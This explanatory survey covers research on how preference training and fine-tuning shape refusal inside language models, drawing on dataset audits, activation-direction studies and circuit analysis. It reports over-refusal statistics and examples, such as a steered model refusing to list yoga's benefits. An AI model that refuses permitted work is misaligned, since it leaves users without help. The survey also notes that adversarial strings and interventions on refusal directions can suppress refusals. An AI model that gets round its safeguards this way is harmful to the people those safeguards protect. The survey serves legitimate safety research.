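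2. **Put them into words.** A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second language model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the team keeps the feature only if the results match its values.
3. **Relate them to the labels.** A regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

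The team applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The features that concern refusal include the following:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14% | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% | 23% |
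| PRISM | Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14% | 20% |
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |

HH-RLHF is a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. LMArena collects public votes comparing answers from different models. HH-RLHF's raters tended to favour refusing violent or illegal requests, while LMArena's users voted against refusals more strongly than against any other trait identified in its data. Developers often mix datasets, so a model trained on both could receive contradictory training on when to refuse.

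Auditing can also help developers correct the data. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the LMArena examples in which users had voted against refusing harmful requests, safety on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

The features capture only part of what raters preferred. Predictions based on them achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance. The team compared the features with raters' written explanations, which the method had not used. At least one active feature matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The team acknowledges that the features are correlated with raters' choices and may not have caused them. Whether they did matters less for a model in training, because it can learn from a correlation that played no part in the rater's reasoning.

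*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) audited the HH-RLHF dataset and found that raters consistently preferred unhelpful answers to harmful ones, which introduced unwanted correlations into the data. A model trained on such pairs could learn that unhelpfulness is good in itself, which is one possible cause of over-refusal.

The first two steps need no labels, so developers can use them to check what a dataset can teach before paying anyone to rate it. If both answers refuse in half of the pairs and both comply in the other half, the labels can't teach the model when to refuse. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and often differ in whether they engage with the question at all. Community Alignment, another dataset, used a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and those differ more in their content. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) concludes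 that when a dataset is built by sampling several answers and picking the best, what a reward model learns depends on which comparisons are available as well as on the quality of the chosen answers.

An audit of preference data doesn't examine the model, so it can't show whether a model trained on that data detects danger or matches keywords.

### When the refusals follow a template

The wording of the preferred answers can make a shortcut easier to learn. If most refusals in a dataset begin with the same apology, the model can reduce its loss by making that opening more likely after harmful requests, without learning to say anything about the request. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether stock refusals lead to safety behaviour that a model learns and loses easily.

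Two safety-trained models were first given 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening began about 1% of the replies to ordinary instructions but over 20% of the replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

The team then fine-tuned models to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a safe reply written for each prompt. The models learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and also produced them for harmful prompts they had not seen. They never matched the individual replies as closely. Part of this difference is expected, because a model can repeat a fixed sentence for a new prompt but can't be expected to guess the exact wording of an individual reply. The similar results for the refusal and the unrelated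 sentence are more informative, because they suggest that a model can learn a stock refusal much as it would learn any other fixed response to harmful prompts. It still needs some way to recognise those prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested how long the behaviour lasted by fine-tuning base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then on 10,000 more harmless ones. For the harmful instructions, they compared stock refusals with replies from their method, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), which has an instruction-tuned model explain how and why each request is harmful. Models trained with NEST gave fewer harmful answers, but they still became much less safe after the second stage, which used only harmless data. Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers to AdvBench requests rose from 42% to 80% with stock refusals and from 35% to 61% with NEST. Mistral-7B's rate rose from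 24% to 87% with stock refusals and from 11% to 70% with NEST.

Kim and Kim's edited examples also reduced refusals of harmless requests, but Zhang and colleagues found that NEST and stock refusals led to similar rates of over-refusal on XSTest. Explaining the harm may therefore help a model keep its safety training without helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

These results come from supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, the team took 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers, and trained one version of each model on the dataset's own pairs. For a second version, they sampled 50 answers per prompt from the model itself, scored them for helpfulness and harm with two existing models, and built pairs in which the preferred answer was both safe and helpful. They then fine-tuned every model on harmless instructions. The table shows the share of AdvBench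 requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | After DPO: dataset's pairs | After DPO: NEST pairs | After further training: dataset's pairs | After further training: NEST pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |

NEST pairs made Alpaca and Vicuna somewhat safer immediately after DPO but had no effect on Mistral's safety, as it was already refusing almost everything. After further training, the advantage was between two and four percentage points. The experiment also doesn't isolate the wording of the refusals, because the NEST pairs differ from the dataset's pairs in who wrote the answers and how the team selected them. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that preference pairs teach a shortcut. In that work, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mainly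 shapes the first few tokens of an answer.

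## What preference training changes inside the model

Many different internal computations can achieve a low DPO loss, but each training run produces only one of them. To find out which, researchers compare the model's parameters and activations before and after training. They can also copy selected activations from the trained model into the original and measure how much of the new behaviour the original then shows.

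### Small changes to many parameters

In an early study of this kind, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make the text GPT-2 medium produces less toxic, meaning less insulting or obscene. GPT-2 medium is a small OpenAI model from 2019 that only continues text and does not refuse requests.

Their explanation centres on the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons in every layer. Each neuron has two lists of numbers among the model's parameters. The key vector, *k*, determines which activations make the neuron fire, and the value vector, *v*, is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it does. If *x* is the list of activations that reaches the MLP, the block adds

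*m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …, where *m*ᵢ = *f*(*k*ᵢ · *x*)

and *f* is a fixed function. A value vector can make certain words more likely. Training can silence such a neuron without altering its value vector, by changing the activations that reach it.

Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments labelled for toxicity, and it classified 94% of unseen comments correctly. They then picked the 128 neurons, out of about 98,000, whose value vectors lay closest to the probe's direction. One of these promoted the words "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and others promoted obscenities. Subtracting just one of these value vectors at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text.

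The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs in which an ordinary continuation was preferred to a toxic one. Training reduced toxicity to 0.208. The model continued "You are such a piece of" with an expletive before training and with "work" afterwards.

DPO hardly changed the parameters. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Every parameter list in the trained model had a similarity above 0.99 with its original, which is an angle of less than about eight degrees. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their neurons fired less. Lee and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes across the layers add up to an offset that steers the activations away from the region where those neurons fire. Someone who examined only the toxic value vectors could not tell which model had been through DPO.

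#### How much the toxic neurons explain

The toxic neurons fire less after DPO, but this may not account for the whole improvement. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO values. If Lee and colleagues' account were complete, this should have produced most of DPO's effect. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores and those from two further interventions. These scores come from a different automatic rater, so they are not comparable with the ones above.

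| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons changed | Four neuron groups changed | Toxicity direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.350 |

In the second study, which Lee also worked on, the toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, about 16% in Mistral and around 3% in the other two models. The two studies disagree even on the same model, so model size alone can't explain the disagreement.

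Yang and colleagues confirm that DPO barely alters the weights, but they dispute where the small changes take effect. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons pushed the activations less towards toxicity than before, and the rest pushed them more. The toxic neurons are only a few of those that pushed less.

The team sorted the neurons that helped reduce toxicity into four groups, according to whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its average activation before training was positive or negative. Lee and colleagues had considered only neurons that point towards toxicity and have positive activations. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO values reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model, and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral. This can happen because the groups leave out every neuron whose changes increased toxicity. The groups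 help to explain how DPO reduces toxicity, but together they contain about half the neurons in the network, so they don't give an inspector a small set to watch.

The method replaces each neuron's activation with a single average over all the prompts, so it may understate the importance of a toxic neuron that matters only on a few of them.

The last column of the table shows that subtracting a single direction from the activations, the one from the toxicity probe, achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction. So although DPO's effect is spread across many neurons, one direction can reproduce much of it. DPO doesn't work by subtracting that direction, however, so this result doesn't prove that the trained model relies on it.

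### The directions that safety training adds

Refusing a request, unlike avoiding toxic wording, depends on what the user asks. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how training a model to refuse jailbreaks changes its activations. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for one round on safety examples, using either DPO or supervised fine-tuning. Half of the prompts were harmful requests in various jailbreak wordings, and half were harmless. The average harmfulness of the model's answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05, where 0 is harmless.

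At each layer, the team recorded the activations at the first token of the answer, before and after training. They then looked for the linear formula that best turns the old activations into the new ones:

new activations ≈ *W* × old activations + *b*

If training had changed nothing, *W* would be the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every list of numbers unchanged. The difference *W* − *I* therefore describes how training shifted the activations. Pan and colleagues call the space of these shifts the safety residual space. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this space into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the shift each explains. The top one is the dominant direction, and the others are minor directions.

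The effective rank is the number of directions needed to explain a chosen share of the shift. If the top four directions explained 80%, 12%, 5% and 3% of the shift, the effective rank would be 1 for a threshold of 80% and 2 for 90%.

With supervised training, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers at every threshold, peaked around layer 20 of 32, and fell back to 1 at the final layer. With DPO, it kept rising to the final layer. Pan and colleagues suspect that preference pairs lead to more varied outputs than imitation does, but they did not test this. The two training sets may also have differed in how their refusals were worded, which could explain a difference in the last layers, just before the model chooses its first word. Effective rank does not measure the size of a shift, so a rank of 1 in the early layers could reflect one small change or one large one.

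In the later layers, the dominant direction alone predicted refusal with high accuracy, about as well as a probe trained on labelled prompts. Other directions in the residual space also predicted refusal, although they were nearly perpendicular to the probe's. Pan and colleagues infer that a probe blends several signals into one. They had to search the top 100 directions at each layer for the best predictor, which makes a good score by chance more likely. However, directions taken directly from the trained model's activations, rather than from the shift, failed to predict refusal.

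#### What the minor directions respond to

Pan and colleagues interpreted a direction by tracing a prompt's score along it back to the words that contributed most. One example prompt presented a harmful request as part of a fictional study. At layer 14, the dominant direction responded mainly to words about the harmful content, such as "divisive" and "ideologies". A minor direction responded to "Imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to the name "ChatGPT".

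The team also estimated how much each direction contributed to the dominant direction at layer 25. The dominant direction at layer 14 contributed 0.517. The direction for fictional framing contributed −0.108, so it worked against refusal in this prompt. Reading the dominant direction alone would show the net result but not that the fictional framing had lowered it. This breakdown comes closer to explaining a refusal than most of the evidence so far, though the numbers come from one handwritten prompt.

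The residual space covers only what training added. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct could already recognise and refuse many harmful requests, and abilities that training left unchanged would not appear in *W* − *I*. Inspecting the residual space alone would therefore miss what the model had learned about safety earlier, including during pretraining.

### Shallow alignment

Safety training can also be narrow in which part of an answer it affects. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. They ran safety-trained models and their base versions on the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every token. The predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later on. Even without safety training, beginning the base Llama-2-7B's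 answers with a stock refusal phrase cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had seen enough refusals in pretraining to continue one, so safety training can prevent many harmful answers just by making a refusal opening likely. Such training offers much less protection when an answer begins in some other way.

There are two main explanations for this pattern. Qi and colleagues attribute it to the data. Human annotators rarely write an answer that starts to help and then refuses, and RLHF scores the model only on its own answers, which soon all begin with refusals. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue instead that the training signal is weaker for later tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that KL divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8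 early in the answer to about 0.5 later.

Both causes may contribute, but the depth of the change depends on the training data. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, it differed more from the base model at later tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before its answer. This training has its largest effect around the decision rather than on a stock apology.

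Even where safety training has barely changed a model's output after the first words, the activations there can still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's reply into the middle of an answer and reads the activations at those tokens. The further into the answer the tokens were, the easier it was to tell harmful and harmless answers apart. This is partly expected, because the model has processed more harmful text by then.

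### Three training methods compared

If the training objective doesn't fully determine the model's internal computation, different objectives might lead to different computations even when they all teach refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026) on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They trained three versions of each model, one each with plain SFT, ORPO and reasoning-augmented SFT. In reasoning-augmented SFT, the example answers begin with a written argument for why the request is safe or harmful.

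The training data were only partly matched, although the team describes them as matched. Both SFT versions used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so the team rebuilt its set from the source of the safety prompts, ending up with 11,179 prompts. This set was smaller and probably had a higher proportion of safety prompts, so the objective may not be the only reason for ORPO's results.

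The table shows the attack success rate on two sets of harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks, and the over-refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts.

| Model | Version | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
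| Gemma-2-9B | Before training | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO had the lowest attack success rates, although its lead over reasoning-augmented SFT on StrongREJECT was negligible for Qwen. Plain SFT refused safe prompts most often in all three models. Gemma with reasoning-augmented SFT answered almost every safe prompt but also gave harmful answers to over a third of the WildJailbreak prompts.

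#### Differences in the circuits

Nguyen and colleagues then computed a refusal direction for each version from 256 pairs of prompts. In all three models, the directions for SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one for reasoning-augmented SFT. The direction therefore seems to depend more on whether the training examples contained reasoning than on whether the training used preferences. However, the Gemma and Qwen versions with reasoning training write out their reasoning before they answer, so some of the difference may come from having that text to write, not from a different way of judging the request.

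The team used activation patching to find out which components matter. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's activations with those from a harmless prompt, and measured how much this changed the model's inclination to refuse. A score of 1 means the model became as inclined to comply as it was on the harmless prompt, 0 means the replacement had no effect, and a negative score means the component had been suppressing refusal. They tested attention heads, which carry information between token positions, and MLPs.

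In Llama, the most influential component after SFT was an attention head in layer 30, with a score of −0.33. That head's score shrank to −0.20 with reasoning-augmented SFT, where a single MLP in layer 31 dominated with a score of 0.90, and to −0.15 with ORPO, which spread the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma, all the components tested had similar positive scores, between 0.24 and 0.47, after both SFT and ORPO. In Qwen, MLPs mattered most with every method.

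The training method therefore affects how a model computes refusal, but there is no typical "ORPO circuit" that an inspector could expect to find in an unfamiliar model. Some finer details are also uncertain. Resampling the prompts considerably changed the ranking of components in Gemma for SFT and ORPO, as expected when all the scores are similar. Two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model under matched conditions also differed in whether the model refused on 18 of the 256 harmless prompts.

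#### The proposed three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety training should have three properties, and that none of the methods they tested achieves all of them:

- **Distributed encoding:** refusal does not depend on a few fragile components.
- **Separability:** pushing the model towards refusal does not damage its other abilities.
- **Granular correctability:** developers can fix faults with small, local edits.

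The separability test added the refusal direction to each model's activations while the model answered 200 general-knowledge questions. Llama's accuracy fell sharply whichever training method had been used. With SFT, for example, it fell from 35.5% to 16.5% when a moderate amount of the direction was added, and to zero with a larger amount. Gemma's accuracy stayed within a few percentage points for all three methods. Separability therefore varied more between models than between training methods, which makes it a questionable basis for claiming a trade-off between methods.

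Correctability depended on the size of the edit. In Gemma's ORPO version, adjusting whole layers along the refusal direction reduced over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4% and raised attack success only marginally. Editing single attention heads did not reliably improve any of the versions the team tried it on. This follows partly from how the properties are defined. The more components refusal is spread over, the less changing one of them can do, which makes correctability harder to achieve.

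Gemma with ORPO comes close to having all three, since it has a distributed circuit, keeps its general knowledge when steered and can be corrected at the level of layers. Nguyen and colleagues count its over-refusal as a failure of separability, but their definition of separability does not measure over-refusal, and SFT over-refused even more. The trade-off is better understood as a pattern in nine models of similar size than as a general limit. The team also did not test RLHF with PPO or a combination of preferences and reasoning.

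### Similar models that respond differently to DPO

The effect of preference training also depends on the starting model. *Similar Models Learn Differently*, which reported that DPO on general-purpose pairs can erode refusals, investigated why some models lose more refusals than others. The team took a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model partway through pretraining and made six copies. Each copy was trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source: two kinds of web text, writing about how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same SFT and DPO, three times each with different random seeds.

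After SFT, the six copies refused harmful requests at similar rates, but DPO made those rates diverge. The *F* statistic, which compares the variation between copies with the variation between repeated runs of the same copy, rose from 3.3 after SFT to 16.4 after DPO. With six copies and three runs each, the usual threshold for a significant difference is about 3.1, so the copies already differed slightly before DPO. However, no single copy differed significantly from the safety-text copy at that stage.

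The clearest contrast is that refusal rates fell more during DPO in the copy trained on ordinary web text than in the one trained on safety text. Before DPO, the web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy refused 88.2%. Those rates then fell by 32.2 and 24.0 percentage points, respectively. On XSTest's unsafe prompts, they fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points.

This happened with reinforcement learning too. The team trained both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward for correct answers. Both learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy. The order of pretraining data also mattered. Most of the protection disappeared when a copy was pretrained on safety text and then on web text.

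The team checked whether DPO had changed the safety-text copy less. In a single run, DPO changed the parameters of both copies by the same amount, about 0.17% of their size. The activations also moved by similar amounts. Measuring how far activations lay along a refusal direction did not cleanly separate the two copies. The difference that determined how much refusal would survive was therefore hard to see in the behaviour after SFT, the size of the weight changes or the most common internal measure of refusal. Other tools might have revealed it, and the team does not claim to have identified the mechanism.

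The result may not apply to large commercial models. In the main experiment, the same 500 million tokens made up about 1% of the earlier training, and the protection was 9.1 points. It fell to about 0.5 points when the team started from a copy already trained on four trillion tokens. The copy trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse and was not better at recognising harm.

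### Which meanings of "implicit" the results support

These studies are consistent with the claim that RLHF and DPO do not give a model a dedicated variable for its safety judgement. In the toxicity experiments, DPO slightly adjusted existing parameters. Pan and colleagues found a dominant direction that predicts refusal well, but they calculated it after training from two versions of the model, and nobody had assigned it a meaning in advance.

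Whether the behaviour is spread throughout the model depends on whether one counts neurons or directions in the activations. In the toxicity experiments, the changes involved nearly all MLP neurons, which fits Feng and colleagues' description of safety knowledge as distributed across the parameters. Their further claim that it has "no clear locus of control" fits the evidence less well, because one direction in the activations could imitate at least half of DPO's effect on toxicity, and one direction predicted most refusals in Llama 3.1. In Nguyen and colleagues' models, the influence on refusal was concentrated in some cases and spread out in others.

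Some evidence also supports the claim that people cannot read the judgement without first building a tool. The researchers needed labelled prompts for their probes and refusal directions, and Pan and colleagues needed a copy of the model from before the training. Even a tool may not be enough, because the refusal direction in the OLMo 2 experiment did not show which copy would lose more of its refusals.

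## Refusal and judged harm as directions in activation space

Pan and colleagues' method for finding their dominant direction requires a copy of the model from before its safety training. A simpler method requires only the finished model and two lists of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Researchers usually call the result a refusal direction. An inspector needs to know whether that direction represents the decision to refuse or a judgement that the request is harmful, but the method alone doesn't establish this.

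### How to compute and read a direction

Suppose each list of a model's activations had only two numbers. Three harmful prompts give (4, 5), (5, 3) and (6, 4), and three harmless ones give (1, 1), (2, −1) and (3, 0).

1. **Average each group.** The harmful average is (5, 4) and the harmless average is (2, 0).
2. **Subtract.** The difference is (3, 4).
3. **Scale to length 1.** The difference has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8).
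4. **Project a new prompt.** If its activations are (4, 2), its score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0.

The harmful average scores 6.2 and the harmless average scores 1.2, so the midpoint is 3.7. The new prompt falls just on the harmful side.

A prompt with activations (0, 5) would also score 4.0, even though it is far from both groups. The projection discards everything at right angles to the direction, which in a real model means all but one of several thousand dimensions.

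### One direction in 13 models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful instructions from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They read the activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's request and the assistant's reply.

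Each combination of layer and template token gave a candidate direction. The team tested the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, and kept the one that had the most effect on refusal and the least on other behaviour.

Adding the chosen direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga could be dangerous. Intervening on such directions can also stop models from refusing. The models included Gemma and Llama, which had been through preference optimisation, and Qwen and Yi, which Arditi and colleagues list as aligned by fine-tuning alone. A refusal direction is therefore not unique to preference training.

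In the yoga reply, the direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have triggered a refusal for which the model then produced a typical reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning.

They also found a case where the score along the direction tracked whether the model refused rather than how harmful the request was. When they added a particular nonsense string to harmful requests, Qwen 1.8B stopped refusing, and the activations lay about as far along the direction as those for harmless requests. A random string of the same length had little effect. The requests were just as harmful as before, so an inspector who used the score to measure harm would have been misled. This test covered one string and one model.

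### Other directions that lead to refusal

Averaging gives one direction for each layer and token, so it can't show whether others would work as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from a random direction and adjusted it by gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks. They sought a direction that made refusal steadily more likely as they added more of it, and they penalised directions that affected answers to harmless prompts.

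The optimised directions had fewer side effects than the averaged ones. In Gemma 2 9B, intervening on the averaged direction lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8. Intervening on the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The averaged direction may therefore carry information unrelated to refusal. However, Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so some of the drop may be related to refusal.

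Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that lead to refusal, and found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone contains every direction that can be made by adding its basis directions in any amounts, without subtracting any. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) were the basis in the two-number example, the cone would contain (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8).

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers combine them non-linearly. The team therefore called directions independent only if intervening on one did not change the other's role. Several refusal directions passed this stricter test.

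A low score on one refusal direction therefore doesn't rule out a refusal, because the model could refuse through another. However, models may not use all these directions when they refuse ordinary requests. The search accepts any direction that has the right effect when researchers push activations along it, and such a push may produce activations that no real prompt would.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

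These experiments dealt with harmful requests. Models also decline requests that are too vague, need abilities they lack, or treat them as people. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with seven to nine billion parameters. Each direction came from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

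The table shows the cosine similarity between some of the directions in Gemma.

| First kind of request | Second kind of request | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | Hate speech | 0.92 |
| Help with crimes | Professional advice | 0.80 |
| Ambiguous | Beyond the model's abilities | 0.80 |
| Help with crimes | Treats the model as a person | 0.41 |
| General safety | Incomplete | 0.13 |

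Directions computed from different samples of the same kind typically had a similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between kinds. Refusals for safety or policy reasons formed one cluster, and refusals of vague or impossible requests another.

The team describes similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical. These figures may overstate how much the directions agree, because ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting the same average from each raises the similarities. If two kinds of refused request are as far from each other as each is from the harmless prompts, the three averages form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with a similarity near 0.5 may therefore be about as different from each other as from ordinary requests.

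#### Similar effects, different reasons

Joad and colleagues added each direction to the activations while the models answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. They describe the directions as a shared control knob for refusal.

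If a model refuses almost every prompt, the comparison reveals little about how the directions differ. At a lower strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction. The direction for incomplete requests was also weaker in the other models. It made Llama refuse 65% of harmful prompts and Qwen 50%.

The directions differed more clearly in the reason given for refusing. When the model was asked "How can I steal money from an old lady?", steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that the question was hard to understand. For the same question, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person (the "person" direction) led to a reply about being an AI, and a safety direction led to one about theft being illegal. The reason in a refusal is therefore weak evidence of what the model detected in the request. The reasons also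 varied between models, since every refusal tested with the "person" direction in Gemma cited the model's limitations, while the same direction in Llama most often led to safety reasons (48% of replies).

The kinds of request also differ in topic, which could account for some of the differences between directions. To check this, the team rewrote prompts to elicit a different kind of refusal on the same topic. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites slightly shifted the reasons given for refusing as intended, and two did not.

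#### Shared and specific features

To find out why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation with a few features from a set of 16,384. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active for refused harmful prompts than for answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same for all 11 kinds. The rest ranked in the top 1,000 for only some kinds and often matched a style or subject, such as legal disclaimers.

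On this account, each refusal direction combines a core of shared features with some that are specific to its kind of refusal. Steering with the average of ten top features also raised refusals, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. However, the shared pool of harmless prompts may have inflated the overlap, because a feature that is rarely active on those prompts is more likely to place highly in most of the rankings.

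The features are also hard to name, and an inspector who relied on a single label could misread one. When given examples from all the datasets, a language model labelled feature 550 as concerning harmful public communications. When given only requests beyond the model's abilities, it labelled the same feature as a request for an unsupported format, such as audio.

The team also computed an over-refusal direction from harmless prompts alone, by comparing those Gemma refused with those it answered. If the main direction represented only refusal, the two directions should be similar. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.10, although it rose to 0.39 when the team computed the main direction from XSTest. The main direction therefore probably reflects much of what harmful prompts have in common, as well as refusal.

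### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

If a model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, averaging activations can't separate harm from refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated them by reading activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template. The model has processed the whole request by the time it reaches either token, so the activations at either could hold information about all of it.

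They chose these positions after noticing that models refuse less often without the template tokens that follow the instruction. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that each model refused.

| Model | With the template tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98% | 81.3% |

The models may therefore complete part of their refusal decision at the template tokens. But they still refused most requests without those tokens, and an unfamiliar format could weaken refusal for other reasons. The test doesn't establish what the models compute at the template tokens.

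At the end of the instruction, Zhao and colleagues scored each request as follows:

harm score = average over layers of [cos(*h*, *c*⁺) − cos(*h*, *c*⁻)]

Here *h* is the request's activations, *c*⁺ is the average for harmful instructions and *c*⁻ is the average for harmless ones. A request with a similarity of 0.5 to the harmful average and 0.7 to the harmless one would score −0.2 at that layer, which counts as harmless. They computed a refusal score the same way at the last template token, using refused and accepted instructions.

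Subtracting one average from the other at each position gave a harm direction and a refusal direction. In Llama-2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Either direction could make models refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harm direction raised the refusal rate to 94% and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In the other two models, the harm direction was much less effective than the refusal direction, so a strong harm signal may not always be enough to cause a refusal.

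#### The reply-inversion test

The judged-harm and refusal directions can both cause refusals, so counting refusals isn't enough to show that they represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it lead to opposite replies. They gave the model a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and then asked whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not.

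Normally, a model that judges a request harmful tends to decline it. Here, it should give the agreeable answer, "Certainly". A direction that represents judged harm should therefore push the reply towards "Certainly", while one that represents refusal should push it towards "No". The results on Qwen2 fit this prediction:

| Request and intervention | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
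| Harmless request, direction added | "No" tends to become "Certainly" | The reply generally stays "No" |
| Harmful request, direction subtracted | "Certainly" tends to become "No" | The reply generally stays "Certainly" |

The harm direction probably changes how harmful the model judges the request to be. It can't simply push the model towards agreement, because in ordinary conversation it makes the model refuse.

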